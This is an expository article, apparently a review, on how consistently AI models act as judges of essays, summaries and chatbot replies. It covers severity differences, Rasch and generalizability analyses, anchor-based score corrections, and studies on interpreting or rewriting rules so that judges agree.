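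A judge can also contradict itself across comparisons by preferring summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gupta and Kumar found such cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries on average, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one. The second range is higher because a document with many summaries gives a judge many chances to produce a cycle. Eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so if each group had an independent 1% chance of a cycle, 43% of documents would have at least one. Cycles may come from random noise on close comparisons, or from a judge that weighs different qualities in different pairs. Repeating the comparisons would help separate these causes, because a cycle caused by noise should often disappear.

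Two runs per judge on a large set of cases are enough to estimate the baseline, but settling individual cases takes more. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time on average, but the less stable questions needed 15 runs to reach even 90%. More runs don't always increase agreement between two judges. If one judge passes a case 55% of the time and the other 45%, their single runs will disagree about half the time, but their majority verdicts over enough runs will almost always disagree.

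## How are differences in strictness measured and corrected?

Suppose three judges score the same four essays out of 100:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Judge B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Judge C | 60 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 75 |

Judge B is ten points stricter than judge A on every essay, so adding ten points to B's scores makes them identical to A's. Judge C is as strict as A on average but ranks essays 2 and 3 in the opposite order, and adding a constant to all of C's scores can't change that order.

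If the pass mark is 65, A and C both pass essays 2, 3 and 4, while B fails essay 2. Only B's difference from the other two affects a student, and it is easy to correct. If the pass mark is 75, A passes essays 3 and 4, while C passes essays 2 and 4. Shifting all of C's scores by the same amount can make essays 2 and 3 both pass or both fail, but it can't make essay 3 pass and essay 2 fail, as A's scores do. A and C will therefore always disagree about at least one of those two essays.

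When all the judges have scored the same cases, measuring severity only takes a comparison of their averages.

### Twelve AI judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made this comparison with twelve AI judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, which scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had also scored. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable during the study and scored only the Portuguese essays.

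On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points lower, a difference of 219 points. Correlations with the human scores don't show this difference, because they ignore constant offsets. They ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across the 12 judges and were nearly the same for Llama 3.3 (0.50) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.53).

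The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the graders, so it's hard to know whether Sonnet 4.6 was too strict or the graders were too generous. The 219-point spread between the judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

On the English essays, two trained human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while those of the strictest and most lenient of the 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. A group of 11 will usually have a wider gap than a pair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were still 8 to 15 times as large for the AI judges. All 11 were stricter than the human raters on all four sets of essays.

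A judge's severity also changes with the task. Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge on the Portuguese essays but in the middle of the panel on the English ones, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the order of severity in Portuguese (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.89), but in English $\tau$ was only 0.56, so about 22% of pairs of judges swapped places. A correction that works for one rubric and one kind of essay may therefore be wrong for another.

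Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. It also fell by 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, but rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. One hosting service ran all the models, and the way it ran them could account for some of the changes.

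Several of the hypotheses that Sunkavalli registered in advance failed. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five pairs, whereas Sunkavalli had expected new versions to change in severity but not in agreement, so that checking agreement would miss the change. Sunkavalli also predicted that the best AI judge would be closer to a trained rater than a second trained rater is, but this was true on only one of the four English sets. Sunkavalli also tested for *halo*, the tendency to let an overall impression influence the scores on separate criteria. A later comparison on the same essays and criteria found no convincing evidence that AI judges had more of it than trained people, although a first comparison had suggested they did.

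The remaining null result is that correcting for severity had no detectable effect on how judges ranked by weighted kappa with the human scores. Sunkavalli found that correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest such change was 0.029 and chance alone could produce 0.107, so the test could have missed any effect smaller than 0.107. Severity does matter if judges are ranked by root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). On the Portuguese essays, a team that chose by uncorrected error would have rejected Sonnet 4.6, the judge that benefits most from correction. Its error was 243 points, the largest of the 12 judges, compared with 183 for Llama 3.3. After subtracting each judge's average offset, Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest error, at about 153 points, and Llama 3.3 had the largest, at about 181.

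### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing averages can mislead when judges have scored different cases. If judge B's average essay score is ten points below judge A's, B may be stricter or may have received worse essays. Assigning essays at random helps but leaves a lot of noise. If each judge scores 50 random essays and scores have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 3 points. If both judges score the same 50 essays and the difference between their scores on each essay has a standard deviation of 5, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

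Exam boards can rarely afford to have every rater mark every essay, so they often use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. The model needs only some overlap in who marks what. If raters A and B both mark some essays, and B and C both mark others, it can compare A with C through B. If two groups of raters have no essays in common, the model can't separate strict raters from bad essays without a further assumption, such as that essays were assigned to raters at random.

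The model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, $k-1$ and $k$. In the form that Sachdeva and Boudol use, the log-odds that judge $j$ gives case $n$ the higher of the two on criterion $i$ are

$$\ln \frac{\Pr(\text{score } k)}{\Pr(\text{score } k-1)} = q_n - d_i - s_j - t_k.$$

Here $q_n$ is the quality of the case, $s_j$ is the severity of the judge, and $d_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if few cases score well on it. The threshold $t_k$ is how hard it is to get from score $k-1$ to score $k$. If judges rarely give a top score of 5, for example, the last threshold is high. All four terms are in the same unit, the *logit*.

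If a case has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the judge's severity and the threshold are both zero, the log-odds are 1. This means that when the judge gives one of the two scores, it gives the higher one 73% of the time. A judge with a severity of 1 does so only 50% of the time. Because the model estimates all the terms together, its estimate of a case's quality accounts for how strict the case's judges were. The model's corrections also stay within the scale, whereas adding ten points to a 95 gives an impossible 105.

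The standard model treats all raters as equally consistent and each rater as equally severe towards every case. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) proposes a version that drops both assumptions and also lets a score depend on the case judged just before. The assumption of equal consistency fails for AI judges. In Sunkavalli's study, the variance between repeated runs was about six times as large for some judges as for others. The effect of case order is easier to deal with, because an AI judge can score each case in a fresh context.

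AI judges are cheap enough that every judge can usually score every case. Sunkavalli's study cost about $460, and the Rasch model ranked the judges by severity in the same order as their plain averages did. The model is more useful for checking whether judges use the criteria and score levels as intended.

*Misfit* statistics help with this. For each score $x$, the fitted model gives an expected score $E$ and a variance $V$. Two common statistics for a judge with $N$ scores are

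$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{(x-E)^2}{V}, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-E)^2}{\sum V}.$$

Infit and outfit should both be about 1. Outfit is more sensitive than infit to a few very surprising scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats test items with values above 1.3 as noisier than the model predicts and those below 0.7 as too predictable. Sunkavalli's infit values were between 0.11 and 0.78, probably because each judge's scores on the five criteria followed one overall impression. The study therefore used the model only descriptively.

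Misfit measures how far a judge's scores depart from the pattern in the data, and that pattern comes mostly from the other judges. In the example of four essays, C would fit worse than A or B, even if C was right about essays 2 and 3 and A and B had made the same mistake.

### Nine models on a scale built by people

Sachdeva and Boudol used the Rasch model to place nine AI judges on a hatefulness scale defined by human raters. They fixed the hatefulness of 70 comments and the difficulty of the ten survey questions at the values estimated from people's answers, with more than 200 people rating each comment. They then estimated only the judges' severities and thresholds. A high score on this scale means a hateful comment, so a "severe" judge is reluctant to choose the hateful answers, and a moderator might well call it lenient.

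Severity ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. With this gap of 1.09, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to choose the hateful answers less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and an index of general ability. Severity again depended on the prompt. MiniMax M2.5's severity went from −0.40 to −1.03 when it received the questions one at a time instead of all together.

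A single severity figure per judge also hides how its severity varies with the group a comment is about. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall severity would predict, while most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily. Shifting all of a model's scores by a constant would not correct either difference.

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the model to the AI judges' answers alone, on 5,990 comments, to check the thresholds. Most questions had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each step up should have a higher threshold than the one before. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no clear order. When two neighbouring thresholds are in the wrong order, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment is.

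Agreement statistics did not show this. On the 70 comments, Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758 among the models, higher than the 0.697 among people. Both findings can be true if the models all switch from one end of the scale to the other on the same comments. That may be a sensible way to answer, since a comment generally either calls for violence or doesn't. In that case, the question is really yes-or-no, and the middle answers add little information. The remedy is to merge answers, as the human-built scale already does by reducing all three of these questions to two answers.

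### Dividing up the variance and choosing a panel

The Rasch model estimates how strict each judge is. *Generalizability theory*, which also comes from educational testing, estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from differences in strictness. It attributes the rest to differences between the cases, variation between repeated runs, and judge-by-case disagreement, which is disagreement about particular cases that strictness doesn't explain. In the example of four essays, strictness explains all the disagreement between A and B, but the disagreement between A and C is entirely judge-by-case.

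Separating judge-by-case disagreement from random noise requires running each judge on the same case more than once and generating a new response each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that the service running the judges at first returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeated requests, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's variances were as follows, with differences between essay topics counted as part of the cases:

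| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 14,552 | 60% |
| Severity | 4,048 | 17% |
| Judge-by-case disagreement | 3,716 | 15% |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 8% |

Severity accounts for 42% of the unwanted variance, more than any other source, but even a perfect correction for it would leave the remaining 58%.

These figures can also be used to choose the size of a panel. Write $\sigma_c^2$, $\sigma_j^2$, $\sigma_{cj}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the four variances, in the order of the table. If $n_j$ judges each score a case $n_r$ times and the panel takes the average, the reliability of the ranking is

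$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{cj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_j n_r}}.$$

If the score itself matters, as it does with a pass mark, and different cases may go to different judges, severity counts as error too, and $\sigma_j^2/n_j$ joins the denominator. Sunkavalli's variances then give:

| Panel | Reliability of ranking | Reliability of the score itself |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.72 | 0.60 |
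| One judge, three runs | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Three judges, one run each | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Six judges, one run each | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Running one judge three times costs about as much as running three judges once each, but is far less useful. Perfectly removing differences in severity would raise the last column to the level of the middle one. For a single judge run once, reliability would rise from 0.60 to 0.72.

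The calculation can also include prompts. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, analyzes simulated scores from three models, each given four wordings of the same rubric. Repeated runs of the same model and wording agreed with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Five runs of one model and wording raised it to 0.78, while one run of each pairing of two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly found in real data that the choice of judge was most often the main source of variance and that further repeats mattered much less.

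A small pilot gives only a rough idea of how many judges are necessary. With three models, Kishore estimated the variance due to severity at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The estimate also depends on which judges are in the pilot. Anand had nine judges score 42 AI systems on questions from MT-Bench and calculated how reliably a single judge could rank the systems if it had unlimited questions. Reliability was limited to 0.60 when the judge could be any of the nine, and to 0.80 when it could be any of the six current ones. More questions can't raise these limits, because a judge's bias for or against a particular system affects every question.

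Changing the task can help more than adding judges. In Anand's study, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 18 judges with a generic rubric, but only 3 with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers. When judges compared two answers instead of scoring each separately, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

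In all these calculations, anything that every judge rewards counts as quality. Kishore made the simulated AI scores rise with answer length, which increased the apparent reliability.

### Correcting scores with anchor cases

*Anchor cases* are a fixed set of cases with agreed reference labels that every judge scores. The simplest correction subtracts a judge's average error on these cases from its later scores. In Sunkavalli's test on the Portuguese essays, the judges' root-mean-square error averaged 191 points without correction, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

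Most of the benefit comes from the first few anchors because a shift requires only one number. If the differences between a judge's scores and the human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$, the expected error after a shift based on $n$ anchors is

$$\sigma_d\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma_d$ at about 160, this formula reproduces Sunkavalli's three figures almost exactly. The shift has a standard error of $\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}$, which is 51 points with 10 anchors, 29 points with 30 anchors and 16 points with 100 anchors. Going from 30 anchors to 100 barely changes the typical error on an essay, but it nearly halves the error that all the essays share. This reduction can matter a lot if many students are close to the pass mark.

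Judges should all use the same anchors if the aim is to make them consistent with one another, because a mistake in a human label then affects every judge's correction equally. Sunkavalli simulated a switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and gave each version its own corrective shift, based on 100 essays. The false drop of 133 points disappeared on average, and the remaining gap had a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

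A small set of essays is also enough to detect most changes in severity. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and used a paired t-test, which compares the average difference in scores with how much the differences vary. The differences had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, so their average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. The test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Reliably detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays.

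### Shifts, lines and matched distributions

More flexible corrections can also change the spread of a judge's scores. Let $\bar{x}$ and $s_x$ be the average and standard deviation of the judge's scores on the anchors, $\bar{h}$ and $s_h$ the same for the reference scores, and $r$ the correlation between them. Three ways to correct a score $x$ are

$$x + (\bar{h} - \bar{x}), \qquad \bar{h} + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_x}(x - \bar{x}), \qquad F_h^{-1}(F_x(x)).$$

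Three methods can correct a judge's scores. The first is the constant shift. The second is the least-squares line, the linear rescaling that minimizes the average squared error on the anchors. The third matches the distributions, so that, for example, a score higher than 80% of the judge's scores becomes the score higher than 80% of the reference scores.

If judge A's scores are the reference, neither the shift nor distribution matching changes judge C's scores, because C has the same average as A and gives the same four scores in a different order. The least-squares line changes C's scores to 63, 79, 71 and 87. This reduces the root-mean-square error slightly, from 7.1 to 6.7, but essays 2 and 3 are still in the wrong order, and C's scores for essays 1 and 4 no longer match A's.

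With 100 anchors on the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's error was 160 points for the shift, 154 for linear rescaling and 178 for distribution matching. Sunkavalli attributes the last figure to overfitting, meaning that the method followed accidents in a small set of anchors. That probably isn't the main reason. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the average correlation was about 0.515. Even with unlimited anchors, the expected errors are

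$$s_h\sqrt{1-r^2} \approx 154 \quad \text{for the line}, \qquad s_h\sqrt{2(1-r)} \approx 177 \quad \text{for matching}.$$

Distribution matching does badly here because it gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores, even though the judge's ranking is only loosely related to the human ranking. By this measure, matching was hardly better than giving every essay the average human score, which would produce an error of about 180.

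Correcting an AI judge's scores by a constant shift assumes that the gap between the judge and human graders is the same for good and bad work. On the Portuguese essays, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human graders on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern arises because essays with very high human scores include many that were scored too high by chance. To check for this effect, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in another. Where it occurs, the shifted scores are too high for weak writers and too low for strong ones.

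The least-squares line pulls scores towards the average, and it pulls them further when the judge's scores correlate less with the reference scores. With a correlation of 0.515, the corrected scores have only about half the spread of the human scores, so very few essays can get a very high or very low mark. If a judge's scores were uncorrelated with the reference scores, the correction would give every case the average score, and two such judges would agree perfectly. Better agreement after this kind of correction is therefore weak evidence that the judges have improved.

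*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) corrected the scores of three strict AI judges of medical diagnoses with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never slopes down. The judges' scores then agreed much more closely, but the correction had also squeezed them into a narrower range near the top of a five-point scale, which may explain some of the closer agreement.

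Distribution matching ignores which score belongs to which case. A judge that gave scores at random would match the human distribution as well as a good judge, so a close match is not evidence that individual scores are right. The method is reasonable for estimating what share of cases people would score above a given level, if the anchors resemble the later cases.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about distribution matching in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They compared 17 corrections on five datasets with five-point scales, and a version of distribution matching ranked first overall, reducing the typical judge's average error from about 0.77 points to 0.53. But one of the three measures behind the ranking was how well the distributions matched, which the method is designed to improve, and another method had a slightly lower error of 0.52. The typical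 rank correlation with human scores was unchanged at 0.494. None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric. A single correction is unlikely to work if the judge is too strict under some rubrics and too lenient under others.

More flexible methods also need more anchors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found linear rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends starting with a linear correction at about 100 anchors, and found that a fully flexible correction worked better with 1,500. A constant shift is the sensible choice for a team with 30 anchors. A team with several hundred can check whether the gap varies along the scale, and should test any correction on cases not used to fit it.

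### Disagreement that remains after correction

Even a good correction can leave many wrong verdicts. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to the Portuguese essays. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, and 1% did the opposite. After a shift based on 100 anchors, the figures were 10% and 16%, so total disagreement fell from 57% to 26%. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from errors in the human scores, but Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

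Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, investigated which cases remain difficult to rate after accounting for judges' severity. They used the summaries in SummEval, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters each, rated the same summaries. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the AI judges' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then calculated the average distance between the actual ratings and the ratings predicted by the Rasch model. This distance, which they call *residual hardness*, is high when judges' ratings vary in ways that the quality of the summary, the judges' severity and the difficulty of the criterion don't explain.

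The rank correlation between people's and AI judges' estimates was 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for residual hardness. Leaving out the crowdworkers and the smallest models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. Knowing which cases divide people therefore does little to predict which cases divide AI judges. The true correlation for hardness may be higher than 0.09, because a handful of human ratings measures a case's hardness only roughly.

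For the AI judges, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard, meaning that their residual hardness was above the group's median, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for models because it requires checking each claim against the source. The way judges use the scale could also contribute. The study's Rasch model uses the same thresholds for all four criteria and forces those thresholds to be in order, so if AI judges treat consistency almost as a yes-or-no question, as they seem to treat calls for violence, their ratings will look erratic even when the judges agree.

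If a team could predict which cases are easy for people but hard for AI judges, it could send those cases to people. Cong and colleagues tried to predict such cases from the words of the text and simple features such as its length and number of digits. Given one such case and one other case, their classifier identified the one that was easy for people but hard for AI judges 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

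## Can a rule be written or explained so that different judges read it alike?

Two judges can disagree because one of them misapplies the rule or because the rule allows both verdicts. Correcting a judge's scores makes sense in the first case, but in the second somebody has to decide what the rule means. The two cases are easy to confuse, so a team may spend weeks adjusting its judges when the problem is a vague rule, or rewrite a clear rule because one judge misread a case.

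Rerunning the judges shows how much of their disagreement is chance. The rest probably comes from a judge if that judge dissents under every rule, and from a rule if that rule divides the panel whoever is on it. The judges' stated reasons can also reveal mistakes, such as overlooking half of a reply. If two judges describe a reply in the same way but reach opposite verdicts, they probably understand the rule differently. A team can test this by spelling out one interpretation and asking both judges again. In the case of the science curriculum that omits evolution, the team could tell o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet that leaving out a well-established theory does make a reply inaccurate. If they then agree, the original rule was unclear on that point.

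### Three judges and the Model Spec

In the Model Spec study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with o3 on 67.5% of replies and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues apparently merged "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" into one label for these figures, so two judges would count as agreeing even if one found a clear violation and the other couldn't decide. The reported kappa is consistent with two labels. The judges flagged 40% of replies on average, which would make chance agreement 52%, and average agreement of about 72% then gives a kappa of 0.42.

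Strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more replies than o3, but the two disagreed on 32.5%, so 22.5% of the replies were flagged by Claude but not o3, and 9.9% by o3 but not Claude. If Claude's stricter threshold were the only difference, o3 would have flagged almost nothing that Claude did not. Even if Claude were lenient enough to flag as many replies as o3, the two would still disagree on at least about 20%.

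Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the disputes come from interpretation. They give three examples and no count, so "most" is their own assessment, but the examples are convincing. A definition of "factual" would settle the curriculum case, and the loan-scoring case needs a ruling on whether a simplified teaching example counts as financial advice.

In the last example, a user asked a chatbot to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. The chatbot declined and suggested sharing the story as it was. Gemini judged this compliant, because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude judged it non-compliant, because the Model Spec also lets an assistant transform text that the user supplies, even on sensitive subjects. The Model Spec would have to state which passage takes priority,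 because defining its words better wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking that settles some conflicts between rules. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. For example, a user's request can't override the safety limits on bomb-making, but a request for a comic insult does override the default against abuse. The ranking can't settle a conflict between two rules on the same level.

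All of these replies came from scenarios written to force a choice between two values, so the same judges would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations. The judges' disagreement still affected the study's results. Zhang and colleagues looked for scenarios in which all five of the OpenAI models they tested broke the Model Spec, because this might mean that the document contradicts itself. Among the scenarios on which the five models' replies differed most, all five models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% if two of the three judges had to flag a reply for it to count as a violation, and in 49.4% if one flag was enough.

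The figures also apply to an older version of the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, so that models can use good judgment where instructions don't cover a case. In principle, a document that relies more on judgment leaves more room for judges to differ. But the change may be small in practice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and effect.

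### Rules that divide five models

In the study by He and colleagues, five open models judged replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They judged each reply against one rule at a time and answered yes or no, which makes it possible to compare the rules.

Of the 56 rules, the models disagreed most on Rule 3, which requires a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They were unanimous on only 6% of replies. The average entropy was 0.81, which implies that they split three to two on about half of the replies and four to one on most of the rest. Two of these models chosen at random would agree about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if each had flipped a coin.

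Most chatbot replies have nothing to do with equality, which probably explains the result. One judge may fail a pancake recipe because it doesn't recognise a right to equality, while another may pass it because it doesn't deny one. Rule 47, which requires a reply to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, has the same problem, and the models disagreed on 86% of replies.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the way He and colleagues adapted the rules. Anthropic wrote the original rules for choosing the better of two replies, for example the one that does more to encourage freedom. Such a rule makes no difference if neither reply touches on freedom. He and colleagues turned each rule into a requirement that a single reply must meet, so judges have to give a verdict even in the pancake example. Allowing a third answer, "the rule doesn't apply", might have removed much of the disagreement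 with almost no downside.

### Telling the judges how to read

Courts face the same problem with vague statutes, and lawyers have developed conventions for interpreting them. He et al. adapted 12 of these conventions from *Reading Law*, a book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, and added them to the AI judges' prompts one at a time. Under the "narrow" instruction, a judge applies the dictionary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under the "broad" one, the judge serves the rule's purpose, even at the expense of the literal text. "Omitted case" means that a rule doesn't apply to situations it neither mentions nor implies, and "surplus meaning" means that every word must add something.

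He et al. tested how models interpret a rule when they aren't told to read it narrowly or broadly. They took the replies on which the two instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad interpretation overall, some more than others. On a few rules, such as one against offending non-western cultural traditions, most of the models leaned towards the narrow one.

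The full test used 5,000 replies and the five rules that had divided the models most. Average entropy across the five models was as follows:

| The reply must | No instruction | Lowest with an instruction | Highest with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality (Rule 3) | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user (Rule 21) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment (Rule 46) | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
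| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit (Rule 47) | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control (Rule 54) | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction. The "surplus meaning" instruction lowered it on all five rules, from an average of 0.67 to 0.52, so He and colleagues are probably too pessimistic in concluding that a team has to choose an instruction for each rule. The best instruction did differ from rule to rule, and the "omitted case" and broad instructions slightly raised entropy on Rule 54.

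It is less clear that the judges agreed more because they followed the instructions. One of the 12, "consistent usage", is to give a repeated term the same meaning throughout. Rule 21 is a single sentence that repeats no important term, so the instruction has nothing to apply to, yet entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.48. Averaged over the five rules, this near-empty instruction produced about 60% of the improvement that "surplus meaning" did. Some of the effect may come from a general warning that rules can be ambiguous, which was in the prompts with an instruction but not in the ordinary prompt. A control prompt with the warning and no instruction would have shown how much.

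He and colleagues also argue that narrowing the range of permitted interpretations can't increase entropy, but it can. If ten interpretations lead to a pass and two to a fail, the entropy is 0.65. If a team then permits only four of them, including both that lead to a fail, the entropy rises to 1. Narrowing the range is certain to work only if it leaves a single interpretation and every judge applies it the same way.

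### Rewriting the rule

The other approach is to change the rule's text. He and colleagues built an automatic procedure in which one model proposes new wordings and another, Qwen2.5-32B, tests them. To stand in for 12 different judges, Qwen2.5-32B judged each reply once under each of the 12 instructions.

In the simpler version of the procedure, the writing model receives a rule and three replies on which the 12 verdicts were almost evenly split, and it proposes ten new wordings. The tester tries each wording on a set of practice replies, and the one with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The process stops when a round lowers the average by less than 0.01, or after ten rounds.

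The second version trains the writing model by reinforcement learning. Each proposed wording earns a reward of

$$0.8\,(1 - \bar{H}) + 0.2\,s,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy on the practice replies and $s$ measures how similar the new wording is to the old one, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term discourages the model from replacing the rule altogether.

He and colleagues applied both versions to the five rules with the highest entropy across the 12 instructions, and then tested the results on 5,000 new replies. These are the wordings they selected, in shortened form:

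| Original: the reply must | Rewritten: the reply must | Entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty (Rule 2) | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family, property and similar rights (Rule 4) | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion (Rule 5) | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
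| Minimise overall threats to humanity (Rule 42) | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity (Rule 53) | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of 12 verdicts on a reply differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.414. The original Rule 42 therefore scored about the same as if one verdict had differed on every reply, and the new version about the same as if one had differed on only 8% of replies.

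These are large improvements, but they don't show that different models would agree on the new rules. The 12 verdicts all came from one model, and how much its verdicts vary with the instructions seems to be a poor guide to how much different models disagree. The five models disagreed most on Rule 3, yet Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on that rule were the most stable across instructions of all 56 rules. Rules 2 and 5 had some of the highest entropies across instructions, but the five models were already unanimous on more than three-quarters of replies under each rule.

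The two full rankings are hardly more alike. He and colleagues list 19 rules as the most disputed between models and 20 as the most disputed between instructions. Eight rules appear on both lists, when about seven would be expected by chance. The obvious test is to have the five-model panel judge the same replies under the old and the new wording.

### Agreement gained by changing the standard

The rewriting also changed what some of the rules require. The original Rule 2 required the chatbot to discourage and oppose cruelty, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. A chatbot that describes a torture method in neutral terms when asked might break the original rule but comply with the new version. The paper's discussion mistakenly presents the weaker version as the original, but its full list of rules shows that "discourage and oppose" came first.

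Rules 4 and 5 changed similarly, from a duty to respect something to a ban on violating it. This solves the problem of the pancake recipe, because a reply that has nothing to do with cruelty clearly doesn't promote it. Most WildChat replies have nothing to do with cruelty, so the new wording can produce near-unanimous verdicts without making the difficult cases clearer. The 12 verdicts would also have an average entropy of 0.027 over 5,000 replies if they split evenly on 135 replies and were unanimous on the rest, and those 135 might be the only replies where cruelty comes up.

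The safeguards in the procedure are weak against this kind of change. Adding the word "not" to a rule reverses its meaning but hardly affects a character-by-character comparison. He and colleagues also asked seven people whether each rewritten rule had substantially changed in meaning, and accepted it if most of them thought it hadn't. For the new Rule 2, the published average implies that four or five people thought the meaning was preserved and one or two thought it wasn't. The procedure had also produced a version that tells the chatbot to condemn and firmly oppose torture, and everyone who rated it thought it preserved the meaning. He and colleagues chose the prohibition instead because it had the lowest entropy among the wordings that most people accepted.

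The simpler version of the procedure, which leaves out the similarity term, turned the rule on long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply contain an original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Judges should find it easy to agree on whether a reply meets that requirement, but six of the seven people noticed that the rule's meaning had changed, and the seventh was unsure.

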